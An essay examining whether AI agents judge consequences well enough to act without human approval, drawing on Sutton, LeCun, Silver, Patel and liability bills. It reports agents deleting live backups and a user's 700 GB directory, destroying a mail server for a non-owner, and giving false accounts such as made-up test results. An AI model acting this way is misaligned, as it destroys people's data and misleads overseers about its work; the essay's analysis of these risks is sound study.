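# Do AI Agents Judge Real-World Consequences Well Enough to Act on Their Own?

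## How AI agents act, and the argument in outline

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A language model by itself only produces text. Once it has tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, some of that text turns into commands that change files, send messages or spend money. Organisations already use agents to write production code, process documents and answer customers' questions.

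Researchers disagree about how much autonomy agents should have in this work. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent chooses and carries out actions without a person's approval. Some argue that giving current systems much autonomy is unsafe because nobody has tested their judgement against the consequences of their actions. Others reply that an agent receives the results of its actions through its tools, and that people and automated monitors can catch what it misses.

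### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary program that wraps around the model and controls how it runs.

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and someone tells an agent to free some up. The harness builds a prompt containing the instruction, a description of the available tools and a record of anything done so far. The model reads the prompt and writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, which says it should find out what is using the space. It then writes a tool call, in this case a command that lists the largest folders. The harness runs the command on the server and adds the output to the prompt. The model reads the list, reasons again and makes another call. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *Risks and controls for multi-agent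 systems* as plan, act, observe and repeat. They say it separates an agent from a single prompt, because the model can see that an attempt failed and try something else.

A few turns in, the listing shows a folder of very large files with last year's dates and names that suggest database backups. The model might write a command to delete them, check whether anything still uses them, or stop and ask. If it writes a delete command, the harness can either run it or hold it until a person approves. These approval requirements largely determine how autonomous an agent is in practice. Claude Code, a coding agent, asks for approval of every action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%.

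The loop usually doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A command's output can affect the next step only because it is added to the prompt. If the deletion turns out six months later to have been a disaster, the model won't receive that information unless a developer trains it on the outcome or someone adds the outcome to the agent's stored notes.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a nearly identical case. An agent has to keep a database's disk use below 80% and finds the backup volume at 95%. It also finds a folder named "active", which it takes to mean backups still in progress. The folder holds the only live restore points, and the agent deletes them. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so a check on syntax or access rights would find nothing wrong.

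### What an action leaves behind

When a chatbot gives bad advice about backups, someone can still doubt it and ignore it. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call this an informational failure. They call an agent's failures operational, meaning that the effects persist after the conversation ends and editing the text does not undo them.

Irreversibility is the obvious part of the problem, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add two less obvious ones. The first is that uncertainty compounds. If the model assumed on its second turn that the company keeps another copy of the backups elsewhere, every later step builds on that guess. The second is that the decision to go ahead is often invisible. When a human administrator deletes files without checking, colleagues can question that choice afterwards, but an agent typically proceeds without any record of what it did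 not know. A saved chain of thought helps only if the assumption appears in it.

Real cases look much like the invented ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent. Among reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. These figures cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often agents do damage. They do suggest that agents often fail to notice the damage they have done.

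An incident from August 2026 comes close to the server example. The developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear out the temporary files that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the clean-up deleted Guillemot's entire 700 GB data folder and a week's work while the agent was testing the script's protections against such a deletion.

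Agents can do this sort of thing without being tricked. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) catalogues harmless wordings that led agents to do harm. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the largest cluster (35.6%) came from language such as "clean up" or "optimize storage", which led agents to delete or overwrite originals to get a tidy result. "Free up some space" is the same kind of phrase. Haiku is a small and now old model, so the share may well be lower for current systems.

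### Where the model's judgement comes from

Training mostly determines how likely the model is to delete the backups. Developers train a model in stages, and each stage connects it to consequences differently.

Prediction of text comes first, and it is much the largest stage in the amount of data. The model reads up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters $\Theta$ to maximise

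$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta),$$

which is to say, to give a high probability to each token $u_i$ given the $k$ tokens before it. A model trained this way has met a great many accounts of lost backups, and it can produce sensible warnings about them. But the quantity that training maximises is the fit to what somebody wrote. If administrators commonly write that year-old backups are safe to delete, the model scores well by predicting that sentence, whether or not it is true of any particular server.

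The model next spends a shorter period imitating worked examples of following instructions and using tools, and is then trained on human ratings. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters generally judge an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call this human prejudgement. Raters also tend to prefer confident answers that finish the task over hedged ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think this preference leads agents to go ahead when they should pause. This is plausible, but the evidence they cite for it concerns what chatbots say, and they call the link to agents' actions underexamined.

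Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. It is training on outcomes, but only outcomes that a program can check. Reid and colleagues regard software as an exception because its errors surface quickly and a machine can detect them. In law, a qualified person has to assess the result, and a long-range plan has no answer key. In the server example, a program can check only part of the outcome. It can confirm within a second that the disk has more free space and the database still runs, but not that nobody will need those files next spring.

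### Three meanings of "grounded"

Writers on this subject often say that an agent's judgement is or isn't "grounded", and they don't all mean the same thing.

In one sense of the word, judgement about consequences is "grounded" if actual outcomes have formed or corrected it. A model that has attempted huge numbers of programming tasks, with a test suite marking each attempt, has grounded judgement about whether code will pass tests, but we can infer little from this about its judgement of backups.

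Sometimes the word describes the ability to predict what an action will do. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) use it roughly this way in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*. An agent needs a world model, which is a representation of its surroundings from which it can work out the next state, and grounding ties that model to observations, available actions and their effects. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a failure of this ability. An agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret for someone other than its owner, apparently without registering that its owner would also lose access to the mail. The paper compares this to the frame problem, the old difficulty of telling a rule-based system everything that an action changes and everything it leaves alone.

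"Grounded" sometimes also means answerable. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that people trust one another partly because anyone who breaks the rules can lose money, freedom or standing. An agent has no comparable stake. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television competition from a production server, and the backup system had also failed. The broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Whether or not that explains the deletion, only the people involved can be held to account.

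It is possible to have one of these properties without the others. An apprentice electrician who has never had a shock can predict one, and an employee with a career at stake can still delete the wrong folder. The argument against autonomy is mainly that nobody should rely on the ability of an agent that lacks the right history. Answerability is a further reason to have a person approve the action.

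### The argument

Put as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. An agent acts safely only if it, or something able to stop it, judges consequences well.
2. Such judgement is reliable only if outcomes have tested it.
3. For the outcomes that matter, nothing has yet tested current systems' judgement in this way.
4. Nothing outside the system makes up for this.

So autonomy is premature.

Premise 1 is hard to reject, partly because its requirement is modest. A careless agent counts as safe if a careful supervisor can stop it in time. Poor judgement in the agent is therefore not enough to prove the conclusion. The argument also has to show that the supervision is inadequate, which is the role of premise 4.

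Researchers who think language models learn what people say rather than what happens are defending premises 2 and 3. A critic could deny premise 2. A new administrator who has only read about lost backups already knows not to delete the last copy, so perhaps reading is enough for a model too. Defenders can reply that the administrator understands what they read by drawing on a lifetime of corrected mistakes, which the model lacks. I don't think reflection settles this. It depends on how well agents predict the results of their actions when asked, which we can measure.

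Premise 3 would be false without the words "the outcomes that matter", because verifiable rewards are outcomes too, and a coding agent that runs its tests can see evidence of its own mistakes many times an hour. People who trust tool feedback reject the premise for this reason, at least for software. Its defenders therefore have to say which outcomes are missing. Their best candidates are effects that arrive late or that no program checks, such as a database restore that fails months later because the files are gone.

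Premise 4 is the premise that advocates of withholding autonomy most need and advocates of monitoring most firmly deny. One can accept premise 3 and still reject premise 4. Salman and colleagues argue that text prediction alone does not establish a dependable link between actions and consequences, but that a harness can partly compensate by tracking the state of the environment and checking the result after each action. Figures from Anthropic also give some reason to doubt the premise. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some form, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, the classifications were made by Claude rather than people, and a person in the loop may not notice a mistake.

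Some critics would still object even if agents judged consequences very well, because an agent can know what an action will do without caring about it. *the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a forum reply to Silver and Sutton, argues that nobody yet knows how to make agents that learn from experience follow commands or care about human welfare. It is mainly about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far larger role, but a more ordinary version of the problem applies to the server today. The model might write in its chain of thought that the backups could be the only copy, and then delete them anyway because deletion completes the task.

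A weaker form of the conclusion stops short of a general ban. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how software teams should write requirements for agents, lists conditions that rule out an agent whatever its advantages, including outcomes that nobody can verify and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes. The paper applies this test when a team decides whether to build an agent at all. If the test were applied to single steps instead, the agent on the server could list and measure folders freely, but it would have to stop at the backups until someone had confirmed that another copy exists.

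## The case that language models learn what people say, not what happens

The claim that a language model's judgement has not been tested against outcomes rests on how the model is trained. It learns to predict text, so it learns primarily about the people who wrote that text. Three researchers have made versions of this argument. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to what a language model predicts. He and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, also object to the way human raters judge a model's actions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, objects to the way a model chooses what to do.

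### Sutton: a model of people

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that predicting trillions of words of internet text requires building a model of the world. Sutton disagreed. He argued that people have a model of the world, and that a system that mimics people is a model of them. It can predict what a person would say in some situation, which Sutton considers a different ability from predicting what will happen. For example, if a company deletes old backups and later tries to restore its database, the result affects the model only if somebody writes it down.

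Sutton also says that such a system has no goal, so nothing makes one action right and another wrong. When Patel suggested next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton rejected it because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a belief about which action is right can be false. A language model's training has no such standard, and Sutton concludes that what the model learns can't even count as prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth.

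The argument about surprise matters most for agents. Patel pointed out that a model can predict what a user will say next, and that reasoning models abandon an approach when they detect that it is failing. Sutton replied that the model does not change when its prediction is wrong, and that it would have to adjust in order to learn.

Sutton's own field has a standard form for that adjustment, called temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps a value function $V$, which estimates how well things will go from a given state. After each step it computes

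$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is any reward it has just received and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If $\delta_t$ is positive, things look better than the agent expected a moment ago. It raises its estimate for the earlier state and becomes more likely to repeat the action. Sutton's example is a chess player who captures a piece, feels more confident of winning, and is thereby rewarded for the capture long before the game ends. This is how an agent could learn from a goal ten years away, such as building a successful company. Alongside the value function Sutton wants a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to and learns from everything the agent observes, rewards included.

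Sutton states two of these claims too strongly. The first is that the next token is always something the model should say and never an outcome in the world. Pre-training text includes terminal logs, error messages and tables of measurements, where the result follows the command or experiment that produced it. A model that predicts the error message after a mistyped command is predicting what happened, if only in a narrow domain.

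The second is the claim about surprise, which depends on what counts as a change. An agent that reads an error message usually does something different on its next turn, although its parameters stay the same. Silver and Sutton allow for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that adapts by trial and error, and list adapting in context as one way to do it. So it can't be quite right that language models make no changes in response to what happens, but the changes don't last because they aren't stored in the parameters.

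By 2026 Sutton was making roughly this narrower case. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with the co-founders of a new company called Oak Lab, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed doesn't object to any amount of pre-training. They object that learning stops once people start using the model. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it for the part of the world it is in. For example, no training corpus could contain the location of one particular company's only live backups.

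Javed names an exception, the coding company Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour. But Cursor pools data from many users into one update, because training on a single stream of experience tends to destroy what the model already knew. Sutton thinks better algorithms can solve this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, and one of Oak Lab's purposes is to demonstrate this.

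### The older argument about meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* in 2020, before language-model agents were a common concern. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation.

In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus, which has never seen a stick or a bear, has nothing useful to say.

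This example hasn't held up as a prediction. Current chatbots readily suggest ways to use sticks against a bear, because their training text is far larger than two islanders' correspondence and includes a lot of advice about bears. But Bender and Koller were making an argument about principle, and a good answer about bears doesn't refute it by itself. Another of their thought experiments has held up better. They imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs and outputs, and they ask how it could learn what the programs do. Training on verifiable rewards supplies what they left out, because it runs the model's code and uses the result to train the model.

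In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that "grounding" has at least five meanings, and that only one, the link between an internal state and the thing it refers to, determines whether a model's outputs have meaning of their own. They borrow a theory from the philosophy of mind in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. A state acquires a function through the right kind of history, such as natural selection or learning. Training on human preferences can provide this history. If raters reward true answers, internal states that track the facts survive training because they track the facts. Mollo and Millière think pre-training alone can do the same in limited domains, and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this link.

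On this account, the stage of training that gives a model's words their reference is the same stage that Silver and Sutton criticise for being cut off from reality. Both views can be right, because an agent's word "backup" may refer to backups even when the agent is wrong to think nobody will need them. Bender and Koller's argument therefore matters less to the question of autonomy than it first seems to. If Mollo and Millière are right about reference, this doesn't show that an agent foresees consequences, and if they are wrong, an agent could still produce the right command every time.

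### Judging the cake before anyone bakes it

Silver and Sutton argue that ratings mostly don't supply the standard of right and wrong that Sutton finds missing from text, because the rater scores an action before anyone has seen what it does.

One of their examples is a cake. An assistant proposes a recipe. Under human prejudgement, an expert reads the recipe and scores it, and training pushes the assistant towards recipes that score well. Nobody bakes anything. With a grounded reward, somebody bakes the cake, eats it and says whether it was tasty, and training uses that report. A person supplies the signal either way, and the eater's opinion is no less subjective than the expert's. The difference is when they give it. If $s$ is the situation, $a$ the proposed action and $s'$ the situation that results, then

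$$r_{\text{prejudged}} = h(s,a), \qquad r_{\text{grounded}} = g(s') \ \text{ with } \ s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a).$$

Here $h$ is the expert's opinion of the action, $g$ measures the result, and $P$ is how the world really responds. In the prejudged case, $P$ matters only to the extent that the expert understands it.

An expert who judges a recipe by reading it can make two kinds of mistake. Silver and Sutton mainly worry that the expert will mark down a strange recipe that would have been delicious. The assistant then learns to avoid such recipes, so it can never become much better than its raters. The opposite mistake is more worrying for an agent that can delete files. If the expert approves a recipe that reads well but fails in the oven, training makes its fault more common. How much harm this does depends on how well raters foresee results. A good baker can probably spot a bad recipe on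 the page, but it is much less clear that a rater can read a forty-step database migration and see that one step will cause trouble later.

Silver and Sutton use a health assistant to illustrate what would replace the expert. When a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network called the reward function converts that goal into a number calculated from signals such as heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. To choose between recommending a local gym and a health podcast, the assistant uses its world model to predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next. It recommends the one with the better predicted result, then compares its prediction with the readings over the following weeks and corrects the world model. If the numbers look good but the user is unhappy, the system uses that dissatisfaction to adjust the reward function. Silver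 and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and the measured signals below.

Heart rate and sleep are only indirect measures of fitness, and a poor choice of signals would teach the assistant the wrong thing. The assistant also has to recommend the podcast to somebody to learn that it doesn't work, a point Silver and Sutton don't dwell on. That person then goes several weeks without getting fitter, which hardly matters with a podcast.

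Silver and Sutton support this with a historical argument. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton say that an agent without experiments of its own would be an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

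This argument is persuasive about discovery but less so about ordinary competence. Nearly everyone who believes in quantum mechanics learned it from a book, and their belief is no less justified, because other people did the experiments. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares language-model agents with brains, makes the general point that the text people write is already a product of acting under feedback. A database administration manual, for example, contains lessons people learned by losing databases.

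### LeCun: choosing by predicted result

In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In his view, a safe agent would need a world model. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes this as a causal model with three parts: state, action and next state. An agent that has such a model can use it to plan.

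1. **State.** Estimate the current state of the world, $s_t$.
2. **Candidate action.** Propose an action $a$ without carrying it out.
3. **Predicted next state.** Use the world model $f$ to compute $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a)$.
4. **Choice.** Repeat for other candidates, and pick the one whose predicted result is best,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; C\big(f(s_t,a)\big),$$

where $C$ measures how far a state is from the goal. For a plan of several steps, the agent feeds each predicted state back into $f$ and searches over whole sequences of actions.

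On the server, the agent might consider deleting the old backups, compressing some logs, or asking someone. A good world model predicts that deleting the backups would leave a half-empty disk and no restore points. If $C$ penalizes lost restore points, the planner rejects the deletion before any file is changed. But the procedure is only as safe as $f$ and $C$. If the agent's estimate of the state leaves out whether another copy exists, $f$ can't predict the loss, and the planner will delete the backups even if its search is correct.

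According to LeCun, a pure language model does nothing like this. It produces one token after another and never searches for an action whose result it likes. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best, which LeCun calls a very primitive form of search. In an interview with Annelies Gamble, LeCun also describes chain of thought as an inefficient way to make a text predictor approximate reasoning. (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, says that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, belongs to the portfolio of the investor Zetta, so this is a friendly source.)

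The approximation seems like it could be good enough. An agent that writes down three options, says what each would do to the server, and picks one has gone through all four steps in English. LeCun thinks English is the wrong medium, and told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is a stronger claim than the "almost none" of the Brown lecture. Researchers can test it by asking agents to predict what commands will do and then running them.

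LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The idea comes from the difficulty of predicting video. If you balance a pen on your hand and let go, anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict the direction, let alone every pixel of the next frame. A system that has to predict every pixel spends its effort on noise. JEPA therefore has an encoder $E$, which turns an observation $x$ into an abstract representation, and a predictor $P$, which works only on representations. In the simplest version with actions, training minimises

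$$\big\lVert P\big(E(x_t), a_t\big) - E(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The encoder can then drop whatever is unpredictable, such as the pen's exact direction, and keep the fact that it falls. LeCun acknowledges that an encoder could make this quantity zero without learning anything, by giving the same output for every input, so the training method has to rule that out.

LeCun also wants several such levels, with the lower ones predicting details over short times and the higher ones predicting broad outcomes over long times. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that his original proposal for a hierarchical version specified no training objective or learning algorithm. *H-JEPA* (October 2026) provides a method for training all the levels together from raw images, without rewards, and reports that planning across levels beats single-level planning with a fraction of the computation. The architecture now works for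 visual planning, but nobody has yet shown that it helps an agent decide which folder to delete. That decision depends on what people intend to do with the files, which can't be seen in an image.

LeCun did a calculation for Gamble to show how little text contains. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or $5.8 \times 10^7$ seconds. If each eye has a million nerve fibres and each fibre carries a byte per second, the child has taken in roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, about as much as the whole text corpus of a large language model. The arithmetic is fine, but the argument is in tension with the case for JEPA. If most of what reaches the eye is unpredictable detail that an intelligent system should discard, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much the child learned from them.

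It's also unclear what a world model has to contain. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports the view of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. The article also gives a more concrete example of the problem that worries LeCun. In a 2024 study, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour. It had apparently learned what directions look like without learning the street map. Because the model was trained for one purpose, the result doesn't show that the frontier models of late 2026 fail in the same way. But it does show that good predictions on familiar routes are weak evidence of a good world model.

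### The exception for code and mathematics

All three men make an exception for some of the work that language models do best, and this exception matters for software agents. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said of programs and proofs that "you can run and check them", so developers can build a system that rates its own output. He gave Gamble a different reason: in coding and mathematics, manipulating symbols *is* the reasoning, or close to it. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that mathematics is different because a model can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas the consequences of acting in the empirical world have to be learned. In the 2026 podcast, Sutton added that in mathematics and board games we already know the rules that determine how one state leads to the next.

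LeCun's two reasons do not always both apply when an agent works outside a code editor. A command to delete a folder is as symbolic as a line of Java, but a program can check only part of the command's outcome. An agent's task therefore does not fall fully under the exception just because it happens on a computer. Writing a sorting function falls fully under it, but tidying up someone's server does so only in part.

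### Patel's reply: imitation comes first

The most useful reply to Sutton is Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. Patel concedes that a language model starts by learning what a human would say, and that this isn't ground truth, but thinks imitation obviously helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task calls for a program only 20 tokens long and the model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible programs, so the model would never find a working one or get a reward. A model that has read a lot of code might succeed once in ten attempts, and training on the test results can then improve it. Developers used this approach to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and models that write whole applications.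 Patel says nobody could have trained them by reinforcement learning from scratch.

Silver and Sutton's own example fits this account quite well. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, began by imitating around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then learned from experience, generating a hundred million more proofs, a thousand times as many, by interacting with a program that checks them.

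Sutton replies that people who start with human knowledge tend to get stuck there. He grants that they don't have to in principle, but says that in practice it has always turned out badly. That is a prediction about which research programme will win in the long run, but Patel has the stronger argument on whether today's agents have learned anything from consequences. Developers have trained models heavily on verifiable rewards since 2025, so describing them as pure imitators is out of date.

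How much they have learned this way is another matter, and here Patel gives a good deal of ground. A reward for the final outcome carries very little information. If an attempt passes its tests with probability $p$, the result conveys

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is never more than one, and the attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long. The model learns that something in all that was good or bad. An animal learns from everything it sees along the way. The obvious equivalent would be to train the model on every observation it receives, but Patel hears from researchers that the simplest way of doing this doesn't work well.

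Patel's summary of the best case for Sutton adds that people build the environments used for this training, and that these environments teach the skills their builders had in mind. This seems to me the most serious limit on the reply, at least for safety. A training environment typically checks the task and then resets, so an agent that deleted something somebody would have needed later gets the same reward as one that didn't.

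According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, an agent that learns from records of other people's actions can talk fluently about what to do and still have a poor sense of what is feasible with its tools or how to recover from a mistake. Mistakes also compound. Suppose an imitator makes an error on 1% of steps in situations like those in its training data. If it always recovers at once, it makes about one error in a 100-step task. If its first error leads to a situation the data never covered, and it gets every later step wrong, it makes about 37 errors on average. Real agents fall somewhere between, and the paper accepts that training a model on its own actions reduces the problem. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards does this in the environments developers have built for it.

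### Same premise, different remedies

LeCun concludes that the field needs a different architecture. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Safety by design could mean that the planning procedure treats a rule such as "never remove the last copy" as a condition on predicted states. The search would then discard any plan that broke the rule, whereas a fine-tuned model only tends to obey it.

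Silver and Sutton want agents to gain the experience they lack by acting more. They write that agents "will act autonomously in the real world", for months or years at a time. They think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation for this. They admit that longer autonomy raises some risks, but argue that learning from experience could lower others.

Although their conclusions differ, LeCun, like Silver and Sutton, wants AI systems to learn by trying things. LeCun says that when a system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys off a highchair to check that everything falls. This is an excellent way to learn about gravity, but a terrible way to learn about backups, because a mistake can destroy data that can't be recovered. Neither LeCun in that conversation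 nor Silver and Sutton in their paper offers a rule for telling safe experiments from harmful ones.

LeCun, Silver and Sutton all now have a financial stake in the answer, because each is selling a replacement for the systems they criticise. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion for LeCun's approach. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised around the same amount in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton has Oak Lab. This is no reason to dismiss their arguments, most of which they made long before they had this stake.

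None of them concludes that people should stop agents from acting. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reports in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that recent security incidents involving agents had exposed faults in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and engineering could control the risk. Anyone who argues from the shared premise for restricting autonomy also needs an argument about the harm mistakes would do in the meantime. They also have to address an implication of Silver and Sutton's view, that an agent that is never allowed to act will never acquire the experience it lacks.

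## The case for withholding autonomy

Some people who want to restrict agents hold that judgement requires having something to lose. Others argue that danger grows as people give up control, or that excellent foresight would make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous. They mostly rely on arguments like these rather than those of LeCun, Silver and Sutton.

### Having something to lose

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers already do very well. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world itself right. On the server with the full disk, an agent with judgement would know that a file listing is only a description, which can be wrong, and that what is really on the disk settles the matter. It would also care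 about the answer, a requirement Smith takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn. Smith doesn't claim that no machine could ever have judgement, but worries that people will be so impressed by reckoning that they use it for work that needs judgement.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give certain tasks to computers even if computers could do them. These include tasks that depend on one person understanding and respecting another, such as psychotherapy or passing sentence in court, and applications with side effects that are irreversible and hard to foresee.

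The point about respect covers little of what software agents do. It can apply when an agent rejects applications for disability benefits, but deleting backups is no more disrespectful when a machine does it than when an administrator does. The point about irreversible side effects does apply to deleting backups, but it is an objection to the action itself and would count equally against a careless human contractor.

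In the United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* (2026), Jia An Liu says that people often hesitate before an irreversible action because they sense that the situation is larger than the task. Liu doubts that agents understand consequences the way people do, because agents experience no loss and bear no responsibility. In Liu's example, someone asks an agent to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent changes its script. The new script needs a missing software package, which the agent installs, and the installation breaks something else. After a few more repairs, the agent decides that only reinstalling the whole system will help. Each step makes some sense given the last one, but most people would have stopped much earlier to ask whether the email was worth it.

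An agent may not need to care about consequences to handle them well. An actuary can price a town's flood risk without caring what happens to the town. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) break agency down into capacities that come in degrees. A system can represent its surroundings, have goals, assign expected values to its options, choose, plan, and revise its expectations when the outcome differs from them, all more or less independently. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has some of these capacities. More sophisticated agents, Chai and Railton add, also have emotion and regulate themselves by norms. On this account, a system that feels nothing can still learn from its mistakes, and caring is one more capacity that might improve its decisions.

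Smith's defenders can reply that tracking cannot easily replace caring. An agent tracks what its training and instructions have made it track, and nobody can list in advance everything that a clean-up might damage. An administrator who cares about the company will notice a threat to something that nobody mentioned. This is the best version of the argument, and researchers can test it without deciding whether machines care about anything. If it is right, agents should be more likely than competent people to carry on past dangers that their instructions leave out. If an agent reliably stopped at such dangers, Smith could still deny that it had exercised judgement, but that would no longer be a reason to keep the agent off the server.

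### Who answers for the damage

An obvious legal answer to Liu's complaint that agents bear no responsibility is to hold the people who build or run them responsible. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of the two most comprehensive AI bills so far. If an agent left its own company's server and wiped a stranger's, the stranger would have a claim against the developer. As a customer, the company that installed the agent would presumably have to rely on its contract.

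Other proposals divide responsibility differently. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, so that private parties and attorneys general could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The committee's text of the bill separately defines a "deployer" as whoever uses or operates the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from liability if they are open about how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025).

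Liability could supply some of the incentive to be careful that an agent lacks. A developer that expects to pay for lost databases has a reason to train its agents to ask before deleting anything, and a company that expects to pay for other people's losses has a reason not to let its agents delete data. The law already makes corporations act with a fair amount of care, even though they have no more feelings than software does.

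But liability has limits as a substitute for judgement. It influences the agent only through whatever the developer did beforehand, and compensation doesn't bring back the only copy of a file. Courts may struggle to divide the blame between the developer, the company that granted access, and the employee who typed "free up some space". A company also can't pay more than it owns. If an agent causes damage $D$ with probability $p$, and the company has assets $W$, its expected payment is

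$$p \cdot \min(D, W).$$

Once $D$ exceeds $W$, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra, so liability does least to encourage care where the potential harm is greatest. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would supplement liability with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

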